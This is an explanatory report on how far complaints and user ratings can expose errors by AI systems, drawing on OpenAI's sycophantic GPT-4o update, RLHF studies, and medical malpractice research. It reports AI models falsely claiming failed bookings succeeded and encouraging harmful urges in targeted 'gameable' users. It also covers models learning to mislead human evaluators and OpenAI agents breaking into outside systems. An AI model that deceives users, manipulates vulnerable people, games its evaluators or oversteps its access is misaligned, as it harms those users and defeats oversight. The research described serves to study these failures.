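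The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment, and neither post separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

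Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they had not been told to look for sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to rely on the good test results and released the model despite these testers' concerns.

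The A/B test could hardly have been conclusive, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI was partly checking the update with the same kind of signal it had used to train it, so a model that had become better at pleasing raters would probably pass.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Complaints soon appeared online. Besides the posts about medication and conspiracy theories, Dai and colleagues found users who said the model had become worse at quantitative tasks, and others who had deliberately provoked it into saying something outrageous. The provoked answers show that the model would give bad advice, but not how often ordinary users got it.

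By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, and the product had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up", but it was also watching its own usage data, so the public posts may not have been the only reason it acted.

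User feedback therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. Ratings usually come from the person the model has just flattered, but when someone posts an answer publicly, thousands of people whom it didn't flatter can judge it. Users could also compare the new version with the one they had used a week earlier. If the model had become slightly more sycophantic each month, fewer people would have noticed, and the monthly ratings might have looked excellent.

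### Models trained on simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show the effect of user ratings alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested that effect more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the conversations those users rated especially high or low, and repeated the process several times.

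In one task, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times, it asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk them out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). A real traveller would complain when she got to the airport, but she would already have given the model a positive rating.

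In another task, users told the model about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and some rated it highly if it encouraged them. The researchers called these users "gameable" and made them only 2% of the total. The trained model encouraged the gameable users and still gave the rest sensible advice. It told the two groups apart using background notes, which contained hints that the gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model also learned to target these users when the notes marked them out in some other way.

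Standard tests would not have detected this. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same on two sycophancy tests and one toxicity test as it had before training. Complaints would not have revealed the problem either, because the model behaved badly only towards people who liked it.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that determined what these users rewarded, so the results show what training can do if some people give such ratings, but they don't measure how many people do. The researchers also say that one of their four tasks, in which users have a good experience after taking harmful advice, is unrealistic. The problem also appeared in the Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. But developers such as OpenAI combine user ratings with many other rewards,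 which should make the effect weaker than in an experiment where ratings were the main or only reward.

### Flattering advice and the people it hurts

Real people seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT‑4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew, so users were already encountering a good deal of sycophancy before the outcry began.

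In the most realistic of the 2025 preprint's three later experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT‑4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and immoral. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

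The experiment compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned participants, so it doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers left out a neutral version after finding that people often read neutral answers as approval. Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so the flattering chatbot may sometimes have been right. The other two experiments avoid that problem by having 1,605 participants imagine themselves in conflicts where the forum had blamed the author. Flattery had a larger effect in these experiments. Participants who read a flattering answer rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right than those who read a critical one.

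Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they would have had no reason to complain about it. If a chatbot tells a man that he did nothing wrong and he decides not to apologise to his sister, she has the best reason to complain, but she never saw the conversation and has no way to give feedback on it.

### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. They used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her judgement about right and wrong, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic, they occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and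 one in 6,000 for actions.

The researchers then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in all rated conversations with the share in the moderate and severe cases, and in cases where the harm seemed to have occurred.

| What the conversation distorted | Thumbs-up ratings when there was a risk | Thumbs-up ratings when there were signs of actual harm |
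|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The drop in ratings in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it appears that people object once they see the damage, because the researchers often recognised harm by the user's regret. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once. Low ratings are not surprising in these cases. Someone who sent such a message and never mentioned it again would not appear in the last column.

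The first row is more worrying. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and appeared to act on them by ending relationships or confronting people. They still tended to rate the conversations highly, so even serious harm may not lead to a complaint.

These comparisons are between different conversations, so they can't show that the risky answers caused the high ratings. People who want a chatbot to settle their personal problems may rate it highly whatever it tells them. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic thinks very good and very bad conversations are overrepresented among those rated.

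The share of risky conversations among the rated ones rose during the period, but the researchers can't say why. One possible reason is that newer models make fewer basic mistakes. If users send fewer ratings about broken code, conversations about their relationships will make up more of the rated conversations, even if they are no riskier than before. Anyone who tracks complaints by topic faces the same difficulty, because one topic's share can rise simply because complaints about other topics fall.

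Instead of using raw ratings as a reward, many developers train a *preference model* to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, and the researchers checked whether choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest increased the share that took over the user's judgement. It made little difference, so the preference model neither had the bias that users' ratings seem to have nor corrected it. This is only a rough test, because the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers and the AI model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

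### Remedies and how they can fail

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it. This did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful urges, but it raised the model's scores on standard tests, which could have falsely reassured a developer. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

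A stricter remedy is to use complaints and ratings only for monitoring, not for training. The developer then gives up useful training information, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Training on half of the complaints and monitoring the other half wouldn't work, because a model that has learned to avoid complaints will get fewer in both halves. Managers would also need to avoid choosing between versions by complaints alone, because that has the same effect as training on them, only more slowly.

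Paid raters could replace users in training. Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are harder to exploit, because a model normally has no information about the individual rater and can't tailor its answers to her weaknesses. Its answers may still mislead her about whether they are correct.

Random audits would reveal the extra errors in the benefits example only if the audits were large enough. Suppose each version of the program makes 10,000 decisions, so the error rate rises from 1% to 2%. If staff recheck 500 decisions from each version, they will find about five errors in the first and ten in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. If they recheck 2,000 from each, they will find about 20 and 40, a difference that would be hard to attribute to luck.

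Like a random sample of complaints, a random audit can easily miss harm to a few people, such as the 2% of users whom the trained model encouraged. Sampling more heavily from users who seem dependent on the chatbot would help, as long as the auditor corrects for this when estimating the overall rate. The developer should also keep some audits separate from training. Otherwise, the model may learn to satisfy the auditor, as the trained model did when it stopped lying about bookings and discouraged bookings instead.

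Developers can also ask people later how satisfied they are. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider long-term outcomes, as do Sharma and colleagues. A rating collected after the trip would reveal the false flight booking, but it might not reveal a false belief, because the Claude users who adopted one mostly kept it. Where possible, the later check should therefore not depend on the user's opinion. For example, an airline's records show whether a booking exists, and a review of the file shows whether a debt was real.

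A model trained on delayed outcomes could also learn to manipulate them. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve, since a model could then learn to keep a user happy for months. Their attempts to train over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, were too unstable to test this. It seems safer to use delayed outcomes to check a model than to train it on them, at least where those outcomes are people's opinions.

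**Weighting complaints by group**, much as Raval weighted fraud complaints by area, would correct the comparison in the benefits example if the office knew how often each group complained. Each of the first version's ten complaints would count as ten errors, for a total of 100, and each of the second version's four would count as 50, for a total of 200. The manager would then see that the new version is worse.

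But the weights are correct only while people keep complaining at the same rate. Suppose a third version also sends vaguer letters, and the quieter group now complains about only 1% of errors. If this version makes 200 errors in that group's cases, the office gets two complaints, multiplies them by 50 and concludes that there were 100 errors. The manager would think he had halved the errors when he had only changed the letter. The office would need a fresh audit after every such change.

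## Evidence from medicine, where patients cannot judge the reasoning

Medical treatment is often a *credence good*, a service that the buyer can't judge even after receiving it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who introduced the term in 1973, gave the example of removing an appendix. The patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the organ was diseased, so she has to take the surgeon's word that she needed the surgery.

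Car repairs and legal advice raise the same problem, but medicine is the best-studied case, largely because hospitals keep detailed records that other doctors can use years later to judge the care without relying on the patient's opinion. Researchers can then compare the errors those doctors find with the complaints patients made, which they can rarely do for automated decisions.

### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

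During a surge of lawsuits against doctors in the 1970s, California's medical and hospital associations commissioned a review of nearly 21,000 hospital records (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000, *Beyond Dead Reckoning*). The sponsors shelved the study, but the economist Patricia Danzon later used its results to make the first comparison of negligent injuries with malpractice claims. She estimated that the injuries outnumbered the claims by about ten to one. But she had only totals, so she couldn't tell whether the people who filed claims were the ones injured by negligence.

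The Harvard Medical Practice Study took a random sample of over 30,000 records of patients who were in New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and doctors searched the records for injuries that were caused by medical care rather than disease and that prolonged the patient's stay or left her disabled at discharge. Doctors then rated, on a six-point scale, how likely it was that substandard care had caused each injury, and counted the injury as negligent if they thought this was more likely than not. The researchers also built a database of nearly 68,000 malpractice claims from insurers' files and matched the claimants' names to the patients in the sample.

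Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) found that only eight of the 280 patients injured by negligence had made a claim. Adjusted to represent the whole state, the share was 1.5%, with a margin of error from 0% to 3.2%.

The state's totals, taken alone, overstate how often injured patients claimed. New York had about 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a report-to-incidence ratio of 0.13. The share of negligently injured patients who claimed was about a ninth of that, because most claims came from patients whose records showed no negligence. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique by a malpractice insurer, points out that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the sample's 51 claims.

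Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with 14,700 records from 1992, in two states where people sued doctors less often. They found 161 negligent injuries and 18 claims, only four of which concerned a negligent injury. Even among patients with serious negligent injuries, they estimated the chance of a claim at 3.8%. Patients who did not claim for their negligent injuries tended to be older and poorer than those who claimed, with seven times the odds of being 75 or over and 3.6 times the odds of being on Medicaid. Part of the reason may be that lawyers who work for a share of the damages have little to gain from a retired patient with no lost wages.

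Making a malpractice claim is demanding, and many patients who would never make one may still write to the hospital. The 1.5% therefore can't be used to estimate how many injured patients complain in any form. The number of other claims that were unfounded is also uncertain, because reviewers can't see an error that nobody wrote down and because a different method gave a much lower figure. In *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers and found no error in 37% of them.

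Even the Utah and Colorado claims were much better than random at identifying negligence. About 22% of them concerned a negligent injury, compared with 1% of all the records. With only 18 claims, the true figure could be as low as 8%, but even then a claimant's record would be about seven times as likely as a random one to contain negligence. A hospital looking for bad care would do well to start with the patients who claimed, though it would need to check other patients' records too.

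### Surgeons who draw complaints

Gerald Hickson, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, found a use for patient complaints partly by accident. According to the center, its patient affairs office forwarded him a complaint, and he first assumed the patient was having a bad day. Then her wording reminded him of families he had interviewed in Florida who had sued their doctors. He asked about other complaints and learned that the office had five years of them on file.

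In a 2002 study, Hickson and his colleagues compared complaints with lawsuits for 645 doctors over six years. Medical Economics reports that fewer than 10% of the doctors drew more than half of the complaints, while 37% drew none. Eight percent of the doctors faced nearly half of the lawsuits. Doctors with more complaints faced more lawsuits, even after the researchers allowed for how much clinical work each doctor did.

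This doesn't show that complaints identify bad medicine, because lawsuits are a poor guide to negligence. An angry patient may complain and sue whether or not anyone made a mistake. Hickson himself says, "What sends people to lawyers are perceptions, not necessarily medical facts."

A stronger test needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on patients' opinions. In *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk*, Cooper, Guillamondegui and colleagues (2017) used data from a national surgical programme that records complications by fixed definitions. They counted the complaints about each surgeon over two years, then checked whether that surgeon's next patients had complications within 30 days of an operation. Of the 32,125 patients studied at seven academic medical centres, 10.9% had a complication. After adjustment, the complication rate was 13.9% higher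 for the quarter of surgeons with the most complaints than for the quarter with the fewest.

That is a small difference. If 10% of patients have complications with surgeons who receive fewer complaints, about 11.4% do with the others. A patient who chose her surgeon by complaints would gain little, but a hospital would struggle to find the difference any other way. It would need to compare nearly 8,000 operations in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference from complications alone.

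The overall link between complaints and complications only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.03). The Vanderbilt centre that funded the study also runs a complaint-monitoring programme, which holds data on over 60,000 doctors according to *Unsolicited Patient Complaints Following the 21st Century Cures Act Information-Blocking Rule*. The centre had no role in the study's design, but the lead author works there, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

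It is also unclear why the link exists. Cooper, of Vanderbilt University School of Medicine, describes the complaints as reports of rude and disrespectful behaviour. A surgeon who treats people carelessly may also be careless in treating wounds, or nurses may hesitate to warn a surgeon who snaps at them. Some earlier patients may also have complained because they had complications, in which case the complaints partly measured the surgeon's results directly. This is less likely to be the full explanation because a later study by Cooper (2019) found that patients also had more complications when co-workers had reported their surgeon for unprofessional behaviour.

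### Reading complaints instead of counting them

In *Patient-centered insights*, the British researchers Gillespie and Reader (2018) analysed 1,110 complaints from across England with a tool they had developed. Coders list every problem in a letter, classify it as clinical, managerial or about relationships, and record how serious it was, at what stage of care it happened and what harm followed. The researchers then look for *hot spots*, where harm or near misses are common, and *blind spots*, the parts of care that hospitals find hard to observe.

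The hot spots for serious harm included safety problems during examinations and poor care on the ward. The blind spots included failures before admission and after discharge, which patients described but hospital staff weren't there to see. Patients also described many small failures in different departments that together did harm, and failures to act, above all failures to listen to patients who raised concerns. A nurse who gives the wrong drug can report it, but if nobody looks at a wound for three days, the staff may not know. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* found similar hot spots and blind spots, though in a health system much like Britain's.

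These findings come from the patients' own accounts, so they can't show whether those accounts are a good guide to safety. *Stakeholders in safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2020) tested this using 2,017 complaints and 59 British hospital trusts. It compared several measures with each trust's death rate, adjusted for its expected number of deaths.

| Measure | Correlation with excess deaths |
|---|---|
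| Patients' survey ratings | −0.01 |
| Number of complaints per 1,000 admissions | 0.08 |
| Positive or negative wording of complaints | −0.12 |
| Seriousness of the clinical problems in complaints | 0.27 |

Trusts whose patients described more serious errors and neglect tended to have more deaths than expected. This was the only statistically significant correlation, and it held after the researchers accounted for staff surveys and staff reports of safety incidents. The number of complaints and a program's score of how negative the words were both revealed almost nothing about deaths.

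A correlation of 0.27 is modest, and with four measures and 59 trusts, one of the correlations could look significant by chance. Gillespie and Reader's later study, *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, makes chance a less convincing explanation. It used a program to find safety incidents in 146,685 online comments about 134 English trusts. The program caught nearly all the incidents, although about three in ten of the comments it flagged didn't describe one. Trusts with more incidents again had higher death rates, and this time the result was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). In 89% of the incidents, the patient's account suggested that staff hadn't noticed the problem.

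The number of complaints can't show whether a trust is safe or its patients have given up complaining, but the details in the complaint letters can help. This is probably the most useful result in the medical literature for anyone running a complaint channel.

### What patients notice and what they miss

Patients are good at noticing how people treat them. They know if they rang the bell for an hour, if a doctor ignored what they said about an allergy, or if an alarm sounded and nobody came. They also notice many injuries, especially after surgery. *Analysis of Negative Reviews of Orthopedic Oncology Surgeons* looked at online reviews of surgeons who treat bone and soft tissue tumours. Among reviews by patients who had surgery, 67% complained of a complication. Among reviews by patients who did not have surgery, 67% complained about the doctor's manner and only 12% about a wrong diagnosis.

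The reviews don't show how many diagnoses were wrong, but the Harvard records suggest that patients' difficulty in spotting diagnostic errors is a serious problem. Leape (1991) reports that negligence caused 75% of the injuries that came from diagnostic mistakes, compared with 17% of those that happened during surgery. A patient can see a botched scar, but if a doctor wrongly tells her that a lump is harmless and gives a sensible-sounding reason, she sees no reason to complain and may well be grateful.

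A patient may discover a misdiagnosis later, when a lump grows or a second doctor disagrees. Of the 18 claims in Utah and Colorado, six alleged a failure to diagnose or treat, and seven were about surgery. So patients complain about diagnoses, but usually after the illness has exposed the mistake. By then the doctor may have made the same mistake with many others. If the patient gets better anyway, nobody learns of the mistake.

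People can fail to notice even a physical injury of their own. In *Outcomes of vaginal hysterectomy for uterovaginal prolapse*, 791 women and their surgeons separately rated the women's recovery. When they disagreed, the woman usually rated it worse than the surgeon did. But of the 11 women whose surgeons recorded a severe complication, three called it minor and two reported no complication, one of whom had bled inside her abdomen.

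### Where an AI system differs from a surgeon

The patients in these studies didn't need to understand a doctor's reasoning for their complaints to be informative. They reported what they saw, and someone else compared the reports with outcomes. The same method should work for an AI system that the people affected can't understand, provided its errors have visible results and patients know it was involved. It could even work faster, because an AI system that handles thousands of cases a day could draw enough complaints in weeks to stand out, which may take a surgeon years.

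But complaints identified the worse surgeons by comparison with their colleagues. If every hospital uses the same AI system, there is nothing to compare it with, except perhaps an earlier version.

The link between manner and quality is the part of the medical evidence least likely to apply to AI. Suppose patients can't judge surgery at all and complain only about rudeness. If 6% of a careless surgeon's patients complain and 2% of a careful surgeon's do, the complaints still identify the careless surgeon, because the same person is careless both in operating and in dealing with patients. Now suppose a hospital uses two AI systems, both trained to be patient and polite, and one makes twice as many mistakes as the other. People who judge them by manner will complain equally often about each, so the complaints won't show the hospital which is worse.

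Courtesy may also reduce the number of complaints about real mistakes. Hickson concluded that doctors who fail to build rapport with patients are more likely to face lawsuits. If patients forgive a kind doctor more readily, they may also forgive a chatbot that never hurries them, even if it is often wrong.

Some of the medical evidence, however, does not depend on how polite staff are. Reader and Gillespie gave rudeness a score of zero when they measured how serious each trust's complaints were, and the measure still correlated with deaths. Complaints about wrong doses, long delays and missed infections should therefore stay useful however polite an AI system is. But many hospital complaints concern physical neglect, such as dirty wounds and missed meals, and a system that only gives advice will not produce complaints of this kind.

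Patients may also find it harder to notice when an AI system ignores what they say. A doctor who isn't listening often shows it, but an AI system can thank a patient for mentioning her penicillin allergy, repeat it back correctly, and then recommend amoxicillin. Unless she knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin, she will think the system took her allergy into account.

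## Complaints about AI systems whose reasoning affected people cannot judge

How much people need to understand about an AI system's decision before they can complain about it depends largely on what they can see afterwards. If a patient with a penicillin allergy takes amoxicillin that an AI system chose, she may come out in a rash within the hour. She can then complain without knowing anything about antibiotics or how the system chose one. A woman whose job application was rejected by an AI system can't tell from the rejection whether the system made a mistake, because she would have received the same email either way.

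### What people can see after a decision

Some AI errors appear quickly and are easy to trace, like a rash caused by a drug. Examples are a benefit payment that doesn't arrive and a flight that a chatbot said it had booked but hadn't. However advanced the system is, people can complain about such errors without understanding its reasoning, because they can see that something went wrong.

Other results come late. Suppose an AI adviser tells a man of 35 to put his pension savings into a fund that is far too cautious for his age. At that point, he can check only the adviser's reasoning. He finds out the result at 60, when he has half as much as he expected. He can then complain without understanding the reasoning, but he has to remember the advice, and weak stock markets could have caused the same shortfall. The company will probably have replaced the adviser years earlier, so his complaint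 can no longer correct it.

Whether a job applicant was wrongly rejected depends on how well she would have done the job. Suppose a program picks five of 100 applicants, and two of the five are worse than two of the people it turned down. Two of the 95 rejections are then wrong, but no rejected applicant can tell whether hers is one of them, because she will never do the job. To judge her rejection, she needs either reasons she can check against the facts or information about how similar applicants fared. If all 95 complained just because they were rejected, their complaints would not show the employer which two rejections were wrong.

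An error can also affect each person so slightly that hardly anyone looks for it. An energy company's program might overcharge two million customers by 40p a month, or £9.6 million a year in total. Any of them could discover this by checking the bill against the meter and the tariff, without knowing how the program works, but few will do that for 40p. A single complaint would be enough to reveal the error, as long as somebody at the company realised that it applied to everyone. Individual patients couldn't detect a small increase in risk this way. If a hospital's program raises every patient's chance of a complication from 1% to 1.1%, a patient who has the complication can't tell whether the program caused it, even if she is a doctor.

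People's inability to judge an AI system's reasoning matters most for decisions whose results don't reveal mistakes, such as hiring and lending, and for advice whose results take years to appear.

### Judging answers that one could not have produced

Researchers who study how people can supervise capable AI models have measured how well people judge answers when they have little else to go on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for human approval makes its mistakes more convincing. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

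The researchers used two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers trained small models on automatic stand-ins for human approval. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

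| Task | Stand-in for human approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A model of how people judged similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | A model of chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Whether the program passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely changed how often the models were right. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote before the training, but afterward some passed all three to five tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes.

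These increases are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll was one of the researchers who found such behaviour in models trained on simulated users. The figures in the "before" column are probably more reliable, since the bugs concern the training. Even before training, people accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers.

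Later studies don't depend on that training. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers per question, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which they knew was usually right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

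Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) answered it correctly, fewer than the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant didn't have to catch a mistake. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the right answer by questioning it in different ways.

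Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure with newer models in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 416 paid raters to 3,957 questions, many of which involved spotting a lie, a factual error or an unsafe plan. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet got wrong, groups of three raters working without AI were right 36.7% of the time. When raters saw three possible answers written by Sonnet, the figure was 20.6%. There was a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, with another kind of help, in which Gemini, a Google model, split the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them.

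Overall accuracy hides this, because raters with help did better on the questions the models got right. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. The comparison wasn't a proper randomised experiment, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers also picked tasks that models often fail, so the figures don't show how many errors people would catch in everyday use. But the pattern fits what *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) calls a recurring problem: seeing an AI system's output can discourage people from judging for themselves.

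Even experts can have trouble judging an AI system's reasoning. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They also did little about what they noticed, revising their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI system was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

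Hearing both sides seems to help people judge claims outside their expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), people without relevant expertise chose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, and reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The researchers designed the study so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Accuracy did not improve when a single copy argued for one claim, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Someone who gets a letter explaining why a program refused her is closer to the people who heard only one side, though a useful program would be right more often than the single copy, which argued for the false claim half the time.

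The participants in these studies judged answers to other people's questions. They had no bad result to point to, no private knowledge of the case and little at stake. The studies are therefore a fair guide to complaints from a rejected job applicant who has only the employer's reasons to go on, but a poor guide to complaints from a traveller left without a seat, who can point to a bad result.

### Why complaints may keep working

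The strongest evidence that people can judge results without understanding the reasons for them comes from medicine, where hospitals whose patients complained of more serious problems tended to have higher death rates. Similarly, the ChatGPT users who complained in April 2025 could see that the model was giving dangerous advice without knowing how OpenAI had changed its training. In both cases people could see the results, so this evidence gives no reason to expect useful complaints from the 95 rejected applicants.

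People also know things about their own lives that a system doesn't. Any advantage they have in general knowledge may not last. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for longer. This suggests that the successful participants had answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the model's answer otherwise. As models learn more, fewer people will know something about law or medicine that the model doesn't.

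More training won't teach a model private facts, such as that a woman was ill on the morning of her appointment or that Chris Robinson had never lived in Texas. In Australia, officials rejected 27% of the failures they investigated in the Penalty Zone after talking to the people concerned, which suggests that such facts often matter. Systems with access to more records could learn some of these facts, so affected people's advantage here may shrink too, but records can also be wrong, as Robinson's was. None of these experiments tested private knowledge, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that this advantage will last.

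Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a company that replaced complaints with a second AI model checking the first would miss some errors that people could catch. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors correlated more with each other (0.60) than with those of unaided people (0.41), and people were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions. But it was hard to tell when to believe the people. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, based mainly on how confident each was, and even the best rule in each setting did slightly worse, on average, than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. Someone who reviews complaints has the same difficulty, and it would probably be a mistake to rely on how sure the complainant sounds.

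Pooling reports may make up for limited individual insight, but only if people are more often right than wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, small groups that read a debate and then took a weighted vote went from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy, more than individuals managed. But if each person has a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of 101 people will be right only about 2% of the time.

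Complaints can reveal errors even when people judge a system's reasoning very poorly, as long as they complain slightly more often when it wrongs them. Most complaints don't have to be justified. If 3% of wronged people complain and 2% of correctly treated people do, a system that errs in 5% of 100,000 decisions will draw about 2,050 complaints, and one that errs in 25% will draw about 2,250. An analyst could be fairly confident that this gap isn't luck. With 10,000 decisions each, the gap would be only 20 complaints and could easily be luck. Pooling complaints can therefore make up for very poor individual judgement, but it takes enormous numbers, because five times as many errors produce only 10% more complaints. If people can't tell at all when they have been wronged, and complain at 2% either way, collecting more complaints won't help.

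### Where the remaining errors go

Complaints could become a less effective check on AI systems even as the systems improve, because developers fix the errors they hear about. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year with visible results and 1,000 with invisible ones, and its developer halves the visible errors every year. After three years, there are 125 visible errors and still 1,000 invisible ones. Total errors have fallen by 44%, but complaints have fallen by about 88%, and eight out of nine remaining errors can't lead to a complaint.

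The idea that correcting visible errors leaves mostly hidden ones is largely conjecture. Wen and colleagues' experiment shows the mechanism on a small scale: training removed the faults that evaluators looked for but left others, so wrong programs passed their tests. But the programs were rewarded for passing simple tests, so this result is not surprising, and the doubts about the training apply here too. None of the studies follows a working system for years. An organisation with regular random audits could do so by recording, each year, what share of the errors found by the auditors had led to a complaint. If that share fell while people remained as willing to complain about visible errors, the remaining errors would be getting harder for affected people to see.

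Incidents in 2026 give limited evidence about who first notices harm from an AI system, although they involved AI agents that got into other organisations' computer systems, not decisions about people. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. An independent researcher later discovered more activity by the agents on the site in May than OpenAI had described, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. In Australia, the developer noticed first. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded this by 12 August, after reviewing old runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September,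 and the agency's security staff saw the email the next day. An OpenAI executive agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October. Hugging Face therefore caught the most serious known incident itself, but a government agency apparently missed a less noticeable one even though it had its own security team, which a rejected job applicant does not have.

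### Convincing reasons and justified trust

Fluent reasons may also stop people from objecting to errors they could have found. Explanations made people more likely to accept wrong AI advice in the experiment by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, and AI models changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did. Checking an answer may not protect people. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched an AI model's long answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. These findings are reasonably good evidence about people who evaluate answers, but we can only guess whether they apply to someone who has just lost a job or a benefit.

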